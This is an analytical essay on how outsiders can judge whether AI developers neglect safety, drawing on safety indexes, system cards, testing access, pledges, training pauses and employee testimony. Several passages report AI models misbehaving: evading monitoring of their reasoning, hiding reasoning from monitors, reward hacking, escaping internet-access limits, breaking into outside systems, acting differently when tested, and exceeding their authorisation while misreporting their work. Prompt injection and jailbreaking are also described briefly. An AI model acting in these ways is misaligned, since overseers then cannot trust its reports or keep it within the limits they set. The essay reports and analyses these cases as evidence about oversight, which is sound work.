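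Timing can also mislead, because some developers may hold back a fully tested model until a rival launches something. Releases made in response to rivals may also be minor updates more often, and these need less testing. Researchers could compare minor updates only with each other, but that would leave fewer releases in each group. Developers could help show whether a model was held back by publishing the dates when they finished training it and when they began and ended its safety tests. The length of testing would then be a more direct measure than the checklist, although faster testing isn't necessarily worse.

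To check the method, the researchers could repeat the comparison using surprise launches that came just after a release, too late to affect its testing. If those launches also seemed to have an effect, something other than competitive pressure would be responsible.

A positive result would be evidence that competition affects how much developers test, which is only an assumption in the race models. It would not establish neglect by itself, because a developer that completes 18 items in quiet periods and 16 under pressure may still exceed its commitments. A developer that always completes 8 would show no effect.

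Once developers knew about the checklist, they could also satisfy every item with superficial tests. Independent evaluators could discourage this by repeating the tests for a few releases chosen at random. Apperson and colleagues describe a study of Italian schools that suggests such checks can affect more than the cases they cover. Schools randomly assigned outside monitors had 5.5 percent fewer correct answers, and about a fifth of that drop came from having a monitor in another classroom in the same school.

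## Public signs of safety effort

Outside scorers would rely mostly on what developers publish about their own safety work: safety frameworks, system cards, research, and promises of staff or computing power. They might also learn how long a developer tests its models and whom it lets test them. A developer that neglects safety can produce much of this material if it has a good communications department, so each sign is only as useful as it is hard to fake.

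### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework sets out what a developer has promised. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices. Five had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

Writing a good framework takes far less work than carrying it out. OpenAI told the institute that it was still implementing its framework, while Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own. The institute's reviewers still gave OpenAI the higher grade in this category, a C+ to Google DeepMind's C, because they were mainly judging the documents. A careless developer could adapt a competitor's framework in a few weeks. It would take a bigger risk if it committed to a specific action for a specific test result, because outsiders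 could then catch it breaking the commitment. The reviewers found few thresholds that precise.

Changes to a framework are hard to interpret. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, which leaves outsiders less to hold them to. But rewriting a pledge may also be a sign that the developer took it seriously, since a developer that had always planned to ignore its pledge would have had little reason to change it.

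A system card lists the tests a developer chose to report. If the card comes out late, people use the model before any outsider can check the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the day of the model's release. But a developer that neglects safety can also easily publish a card on time, and can make it long by including tests that its model was sure to pass.

Publishing unfavorable test results is harder for a negligent developer to imitate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also reported that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, so it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. A developer would not have such results without running the tests, and would leave them out if it cared only about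 its image.

Even an honest developer's model card may describe a slightly different model from the one it releases. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, and that its summary in the model card didn't mention them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent testing doesn't always confirm what they report.

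### Testing time and outside testers

The length of testing measures how much opportunity testers had to find problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release, to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respectively, was between two and three weeks.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers complained of having far less time than before to study models, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage limit before they can finish a large evaluation. Axios doesn't identify the developers responsible, so these accounts aren't evidence against any particular company. Testers also have an interest in longer contracts and better access.

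Testing may get shorter because a developer has automated it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time from months to days, and OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This could be true, since a set of tests that sends a model 300,000 questions takes about three weeks at 10 questions a minute but only two days at 100.

This explanation doesn't fit the July accounts well. Automation saves time only if testers can send more questions per minute, and usage limits prevented that. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the institute that they limited outside testers' use, though with higher limits than for ordinary customers. Automation also does little to speed up work that depends on people, such as inventing a new attack.

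An outsider who learns only that testing took a week should become slightly more suspicious that the developer is neglecting safety. If 60 percent of neglectful developers and 40 percent of careful ones test that briefly, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. A neglectful developer that copied a long testing period would lose ground in a close race, but it could wait a month and still test very little.

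The access testers receive is a better sign of safety effort than the time they are given. OpenAI and Meta gave some testers a version of the model without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's field. This access lets testers see what a model can do when its safeguards fail, and it makes them more likely to find problems that would embarrass a careless developer.

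A developer can limit that exposure by controlling what testers publish. OpenAI requires testers to get its approval before they release results from pre-launch testing, although METR has said that OpenAI's review of one METR report didn't change the conclusions. Google DeepMind writes its own summaries of testers' findings and has the final say over them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

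Outside testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI told the institute that many of its own teams were using GPT-5.5 before outsiders finished testing it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the most important barrier, because a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests. An observer who counts only the days before a public launch would miss this risk.

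### Research and staff

Published safety research shows only the work that a developer is willing to share, so a developer that keeps its best safety methods secret will look less careful than it is. Good papers require skilled researchers, which makes them harder to copy than a safety framework. But a small team can publish papers steadily without any influence over which products the company releases.

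The institute's reviewers found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had an explicit strategy for keeping much more powerful AI under control. The three companies' grades of D+, D+ and D were still the highest in this category because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

Staff numbers should be a more direct measure of effort, but outsiders rarely get them. The institute asked companies roughly how many technical employees worked on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer graded D- overall, gave a figure ("10+"). OpenAI listed eight teams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams, but none of the three gave staff numbers.

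A company could easily inflate its count of safety staff by moving people who already filter spam or train chatbots to be polite into its safety department, without doing any new work. The count can also be too low if engineers elsewhere in the company do safety work, as Musk says they do at xAI. An observer would learn more from changes in one company's count over time, provided that the company kept the same definition of safety staff.

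### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

The computing power a safety team actually receives is harder to fake than a headcount, because the team can't run large experiments without it. A developer can, however, promise computing power and not deliver it.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date".

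OpenAI's promise covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. Suppose that the amount secured was 100 units, and that OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. It would use 1,500 units over four years. The promise as worded would cover 20 of them, or 1.3 percent, while a fifth of everything would be 300.

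The team doesn't seem to have known what it was due either. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never explained whether it would spread the compute evenly over the four years or provide most of it at the end. They also said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power, and that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Leike and Sutskever left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

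OpenAI could have argued in early 2024 that it still had three years to deliver, but this argument became much weaker once the team no longer existed. It could also have counted safety work by other teams, though outsiders can't check this because OpenAI never published how much compute each team used.

OpenAI's pledge was weak evidence of safety effort from the start, because a careless developer could have made it just as easily and gained the same good publicity. It would have been much stronger evidence if OpenAI had stated the amount in chip-hours, published a schedule and let an outsider confirm delivery.

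OpenAI cited a newer pledge in its answers to the institute. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes safety research and independent testing. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. OpenAI didn't specify in its answer how much of either sum will go to AI resilience, so the foundation could keep its promise while spending very little on safety.

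### Inside the AI Safety Index

The index combines many of these signs into one grade. Its 37 indicators fall into six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI systems that might escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, news reports and tests by other organisations. For the July 2026 edition, they also sent companies 35 questions on subjects such as whistleblower protection and access for outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The other four did not, including xAI, which had always answered before.

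Seven researchers and policy experts then graded the companies from A to F, each covering the categories that matched their expertise. They judged companies against fixed standards, not against each other. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each category and then averaged the six categories. The table compares the results with the December 2025 scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

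| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D | F |
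| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | D- | F |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, and the July edition still lists it as a C+ in one sentence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. If all seven reviewers graded every category and their grades in each had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the overall score would have a standard error of about 0.11, even if errors in the six categories were independent.

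Scores are also harder to compare over time because the July edition added two indicators, on military work and on companies' responses to serious incidents. A company's score could therefore fall without any change in its behaviour.

### Conduct or disclosure

The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety practice from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Removing the information-sharing category would hardly change the ranking, but most of the other categories also depend on what companies disclose.

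Z.ai and DeepSeek both received an F for risk assessment, but on different evidence. Z.ai admitted in the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. For DeepSeek, the only evidence was that nobody could find a public mention of such testing.

The institute also treats silence as evidence about human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without an AI system's help. It concludes that no company ran one on the flagship models it assessed. For eight of the nine companies, the evidence sheets record only that no trial was mentioned. The institute's conclusion is probably a fair guess, since a company would usually want credit for such work, but a developer might keep a trial secret if it revealed how to make a weapon.

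A company can therefore improve its grade by publishing more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) suggested ways for companies to raise their scores "with relatively modest effort", many of which involved publishing a policy or test results. Publishing has some value in itself because it gives outsiders something to check. But a company that publishes a policy it already had receives a better grade without becoming safer.

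The current harms category comes closest to measuring conduct, because it includes other organisations' tests of released models. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta in this category but worse on information sharing. Reviewers also considered lawsuits and public scandals, which become more likely as a product gains users, so the category doesn't measure effort alone.

Critics question the reviewers as well as the method. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. These views could make the grades too low for every company, but they wouldn't explain why Anthropic scored eight times as high as Mistral.

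Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to grading a model's default safeguards. It doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework, since companies with open models can publish one too.

### A rating based on behaviour

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a rating in December 2026 based on testing models rather than reading documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the rating's 17 sets of tests. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Another measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material the model reads.

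OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of the reward-hacking tests, the lowest rate of any model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. But Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack by prompt injection. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 94.3 percent for an open model from Nvidia.

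Google DeepMind came third in the institute's index, and its models were near the bottom of one of Gray Swan's rankings and at the top of another. A single company grade doesn't show these differences. But Gray Swan's results can't show whether a company tested its models thoroughly, protected its staff from retaliation or monitored AI systems in its own offices.

A developer can't improve its results in Gray Swan's tests just by publishing a document. It could train a model specifically to pass them, though, and a capable model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Its low cheating rate is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the model couldn't recognise tests.

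Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It also develops safety tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to a favourable result.

### Costly signals

Economists use the term "costly signal" for a sign that deserves trust because a careless developer would be unwilling to copy it, since it would lose more than it gained. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value education even when it teaches nothing useful for the job. Education may still identify able workers if less able ones find it harder to obtain.

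Let V be what a developer gains when others believe it is careful. An act separates careful developers from careless ones if

cost to a careful developer < V < cost to a careless developer

Suppose V is $50 million. If a polished system card costs either kind of developer $2 million, both will publish one, so outsiders can't use it to tell them apart. If unrestricted outside testing costs a careful developer $20 million in staff time and delays, but costs a careless one $80 million because the testers would uncover expensive problems, only the careful developer will agree to it.

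An expensive safety effort isn't enough to show that a developer is careful. Careful and careless developers would give up the same number of chips by devoting a fifth of their compute to safety. The careful one would do so more readily because it values the research, but a rich, careless developer might still do it if a good reputation were worth enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that these offers depend on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A careless developer that expected no such agreement could make the same offer with little risk of having to keep it.

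An act also stops being a sign of safety effort once every developer has to do it. Hiring external safety auditors voluntarily would set a developer apart, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. After that, outsiders can learn more from the auditors' findings than from a developer's willingness to hire them.

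### The pauses of 2026

Pausing training looks like a credible sign of safety effort, because the developer loses time while its rivals continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause, after the Hugging Face attack, in the training of models meant for release. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

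OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping the training of its most capable models after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access. By mid-November it had only recently resumed training and had cut the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a developer gives up with these pauses. The developer can use idle training chips to serve paying customers or run other experiments, and researchers can prepare the next training run while they wait. A two-week pause may also delay a release by less than two weeks if something other than training was holding it up.

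Even a careless developer might well pause after a public incident, because it would have lawsuits, regulators and worried customers to consider and would need to fix the weakness before the same thing happened again. A pause after an incident is therefore weaker evidence of care than a pause before one.

If a developer pauses after an incident, an observer should weigh the two together. Suppose an incident is twice as likely at a neglectful developer as at a careful one, so it raises the observer's suspicion of neglect from 30 to 46 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of careful developers and 50 percent of neglectful ones pause afterwards. The pause then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, and lowers the suspicion to 35 percent, which is still slightly higher than before the incident.

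A pause without an incident would be much stronger evidence that a developer takes safety seriously. If 10 percent of careful developers and 1 percent of neglectful ones would ever pause unprompted, such a pause would lower a 30 percent probability of neglect to about 4 percent.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in late September to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a better candidate for a costly signal than the pauses. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests revealed problems. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

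A developer that ran no such tests would have had no results to act on, and a reckless one might have released the model anyway. The decision also seems to have set OpenAI back. It released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned date. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, that delay amounts to about 0.7 to 1.8 points, enough to matter when OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level.

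OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a misleading account of its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision. OpenAI was also raising money at the time and was under heavy scrutiny after the summer's incidents, so another incident could have been expensive.

GPT-6.2 Astra makes OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 harder to judge. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. That resembles one of the faults behind the decision. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1. An outsider would need GPT-6.1's results on the same test to tell whether OpenAI had reduced the problem or decided to accept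 it.

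## What employees know and outsiders do not

OpenAI's staff can make that comparison because they have GPT-6.1's results. Employees know a lot that would help an outsider judge a developer's safety effort, but few know everything relevant, and those who speak publicly may not be typical.

### Models that only employees use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The paper found only a few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, which imitates human voices, more than a year before the public heard of it. An Anthropic employee has said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November.

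At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, six months of progress equals 7 points on the capability index, more than three times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. An outsider who ranks developers by their released models could therefore get the order wrong.

A long delay before release isn't a sign of neglect. OpenAI said it spent the six months before GPT-4's release making the model safer, and Stix and colleagues commend its caution with Voice Engine. How employees use a model in the meantime matters more. A developer can start using a model before adding any safeguards, and researchers often work with versions that never refuse a request. The developer also has less reason to make an internal model reliable, because no customer will complain.

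Outsiders can't see whether an internal model can change the company's code, start training runs or read its security settings. Stix and colleagues admit that much of their discussion is speculative for this reason.

By November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind the Lean proof checker and its library, Mathlib, said they had verified it. A correct proof would give outsiders evidence of the model's mathematical ability, but not of its safety or how carefully Anthropic handles it.

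### Tests, objections, resources and near misses

Employees may know which tests the company dropped and which ones the model failed. A system card with 20 good results looks the same whether the company ran 20 tests or ran 60 and left out 40.

Employees may know who objected to a launch. Outsiders can't tell whether everyone supported it or it went ahead over the safety team's protests. An overruled objection is only modest evidence of neglect, though, because somebody will object to most big decisions at a company where objecting is safe. It is stronger evidence if the objector identified a specific danger and nobody investigated it.

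Employees can often see what resources safety work actually gets. OpenAI's Superalignment team knew that the company was refusing its requests for computing power, but the public found out only in May 2024, ten months after OpenAI pledged computing power to the team. When Jan Leike resigned that month, he wrote that OpenAI's safety culture had lost out to "shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

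A near miss is a failure that somebody catches before it does harm. OpenAI disclosed a partial one in September 2026, when a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically, as it should have, according to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. If a company has 30 near misses for every public incident, its employees have far more evidence than outsiders about whether its safeguards work.

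### Why one employee rarely sees the whole

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. It means that an organisation's division of work, reporting lines and specialised language keep people from knowing what is going on, even if nobody is hiding anything.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who approved the launch didn't know about the objection because the NASA managers who had heard it didn't pass it on.

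A concern may never reach the chief executive even if most managers would pass it on. If it has to go through four managers and each has an 80 percent chance of forwarding it, it gets through only about 41 percent of the time (0.8^4). Managers also shorten what they forward, so the chief executive may receive the conclusion without the doubts.

An AI developer may have separate teams for training models, testing them for dangerous capabilities, monitoring them and securing the company's computers. The training team might take a risk because it believes the monitoring system will shut down a misbehaving model. The monitoring team might know that nobody has tested the shutdown, but not know that the training team is relying on it. Members of both teams could honestly say that they had worked carefully. Developers also restrict access to sensitive projects to prevent leaks, which makes it harder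 for employees to learn what other teams are doing.

Safety staff may overestimate how often a model misbehaves, because their job is to look at what goes wrong. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of a million runs, and the monitoring system flags all 100 along with 100 harmless ones. A reviewer who reads the flagged runs will learn a lot about how the model fails, but half of those runs contain misbehaviour, compared with only 0.01 percent of all runs.

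Loyalty and money also affect what employees notice and are willing to say. Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI amid controversy over its Pentagon deal, but her statement, quoted by Gizmodo, expressed "deep respect for Sam and the team". An employee with $2 million in company shares loses $100,000 if a scandal lowers their value by 5 percent. Criticism from someone who still holds shares is therefore more credible than their praise.

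凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that after several AI researchers resigned in 2026, some readers demanded that such people disclose how much stock they owned and how much they had sold. This information would be useful. But people who have already sold shares have less to lose financially by speaking out, whether their claims are true or false, so the sale isn't a reason to dismiss what they say.

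### David Robinson's essay on OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI around the beginning of October 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped write its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. Few people were better placed to compare what OpenAI published about its safety work with the work itself.

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures that will get bigger as models become more capable. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* relays his proposal that AI companies operate more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with enough layers of backup that one human mistake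 can't cause a disaster.

Robinson also praised his former colleagues, writing that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Someone who only wanted to damage the company would have had little reason to include this.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also listed improvements under way, including tighter security for research and testing, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. The pauses of 2026 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support the first part of this reply. The rest mostly describes changes OpenAI was making, so it doesn't rebut Robinson's claim that the company had been moving too fast.

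Robinson's strongest evidence is about how OpenAI works, but whether it shows neglect depends on the standard applied. He wants OpenAI to be as careful as a nuclear operator, which is far more careful than its own framework requires. A reader could accept everything he reports and still think OpenAI kept its commitments.

Robinson wrote that he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe, running nuclear reactors or preventing financial crashes. This should be fairly easy to check, because OpenAI could name any such employees. Robinson might not have met them, but if safety experts from other industries had much influence at OpenAI, he would probably have come across at least one, since he was in charge of its safety reports.

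### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. His lawsuit, filed in June 2026, alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and later fired Kim. It accuses xAI and SpaceX of retaliation and wrongful discharge, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

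Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports further allegations from the complaint. Ba allegedly indicated he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly, and told Kim that "AI will kill us all anyway." Kim also accuses him of misrepresenting figures to avoid an audit that EU rules required for a model called Grok Code 1. According to the complaint, Musk eventually had to intervene.

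If Ba ignored Musk's instructions, xAI fell short of its own requirements, and Musk may not have known how far. Internal messages, test results and whatever xAI sent to EU regulators could support or refute much of this. Kim has an interest in the outcome, since he is seeking damages and is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But he has put his name to his claims, and xAI's lawyers can question him about them under oath.

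Kim also gives a different explanation for an incident outsiders already knew about. In 2025 Grok produced extremist messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. Kim says he had repeatedly warned that releasing Grok without adequate safeguards would lead to unlawful behaviour. Written warnings from before the incident would make neglect considerably more likely, because xAI would have known about the danger and released Grok anyway.

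Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented when these reports came out. Later news coverage doesn't seem to include a reply or a ruling, so the claims remain allegations.

### The rift at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

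The employees had two main technical worries. Models rewarded for passing tests can learn to exploit the scoring and get around restrictions, and some internal models hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them.

These worries are about how dangerous the models are, not how hard the companies are working to make them safe. A careful developer might find the same problems, perhaps sooner. Axios' sources came closer to alleging neglect when they said they feared executives would put profits first. But this is a prediction, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that the Axios article neither named these employees nor included the executives' response to that charge.

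OpenAI told Axios that it had new safety rules, which might delay some releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back releases even to its own disadvantage. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic also said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. The claim about the delay is the easiest of these to test, because Anthropic could give an auditor the dates.

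The New Voice of Ukraine describes the dispute as a split between researchers and executives, though some of the most senior people also want to slow down. Two days before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. Inc. Russia adds that outsiders can't yet judge the employees' warnings independently, because the details of the unreleased models are secret.

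### Who speaks in public

People who talk to reporters are not a random sample of employees. If a company has 1,000 researchers and 97 percent of them are satisfied with its safety work, a reporter could still find 30 critical sources. The number of critical sources is therefore much less informative when outsiders don't know how many people could have spoken.

A letter that many employees sign is somewhat better evidence, because signing it is easier than resigning or contacting a reporter. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). But the letter was about what the industry should do, and employees could agree with it while thinking that their own employer is careful.

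Employees also resign for reasons unrelated to safety effort. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. An observer who counted every well-publicised departure as a safety protest would overestimate the evidence of neglect.

Employees with the same fears can make different choices about whether to stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. He added that executives speak more moderately to the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports, but still worked there. Anthropic responded that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, according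 to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

A careful company may have as many public resignations as a careless one, because it hires more people who worry about safety and they feel free to explain why they are leaving. The table below compares two imaginary companies over one year.

| | Careful, candid company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 20 |
| Leave over safety | 4% (4 people) | 30% (6 people) |
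| Leavers who say so publicly | 75% (3 people) | 50% (3 people) |

Outsiders would typically see three public resignations at each company. If these are the only two kinds of company, three resignations have a likelihood ratio of about 1, and an observer who initially put the probability of neglect at 30 percent should leave it there. Learning how many safety staff each company has would change that estimate, because three resignations out of 20 are much stronger evidence of neglect than three out of 100.

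What the leavers say can also help distinguish the two companies. Suppose 10 percent of public leavers from the careful company and 40 percent from the careless one allege a specific broken commitment. If people make these decisions independently, the chance of at least one such allegation in a year is about 26 percent at the careful company and 71 percent at the careless one. Seeing at least one allegation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which would raise a 30 percent suspicion that a company is careless to 54 percent.

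Several accounts may also rest on the same information. If each of Axios' sources counted as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, 24 of them would have a combined ratio of nearly 17,000, enough to convince almost anyone. If all 24 had read the same internal test report, the combined ratio might be no more than 1.5, which raises a 30 percent suspicion only to 39 percent. The true ratio is presumably somewhere in between, but outsiders can't work it out without knowing what each person saw.

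According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff that AI companies weren't careful enough. His conclusion, too, may partly reflect theirs, although his experience of writing safety reports is his own. In xAI's case, Kim could have been one of the anonymous former employees quoted in earlier articles, so his lawsuit may not be entirely new evidence.

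Testimony deserves the most weight when a named person describes first-hand events, gives details that records could confirm, and has something to lose by speaking. Kim's claim about the EU audit meets these conditions better than a general complaint about culture does, but it still needs confirmation from the records.

### What silence means

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. For many, those shares were most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, shared details with a reporter at Vox, and OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements. The practice went back to at least 2019, so the silence of people who left during those five years is very weak evidence that they had no complaints.

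If a similar agreement meant that only 5 percent of people leaving the careless company in the table spoke out, the chance of hearing from none of them in a year would be 74 percent. The chance is only 5 percent at the careful, candid company, so silence would be about 15 times as likely at the careless one. But a careful company that imposed the same agreement would have an 82 percent chance of silence, so among companies with such agreements, an observer could learn almost nothing from silence.

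Employees may also keep quiet because they fear losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three researchers who worked on safety and alignment. It said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, replied that the kind of information mattered and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed enough to justify such serious action. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since even a careful company must protect its secrets. But employees who aren't sure what the rules allow might not report a legitimate concern.

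Arbitration agreements can keep disputes out of public view by sending them to a private hearing instead of a court. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks* reports that on 10 November 2026, a US appeals court let eight former SpaceX engineers sue in open court even though they had signed such agreements. The court relied on a 2022 law that makes an exception for sexual harassment and assault. An employee dismissed only for complaining about AI safety couldn't use that exception.

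### Channels and legal protection

For a long time, the main difficulty for AI employees who wanted to report careless development was that much of it was legal, and general whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California's labour code, for example, protects employees who tell a supervisor or the government about a suspected breach of the law. This may explain why Kim says in his complaint that he warned that xAI would "commit unlawful acts", and not only that Grok was unsafe.

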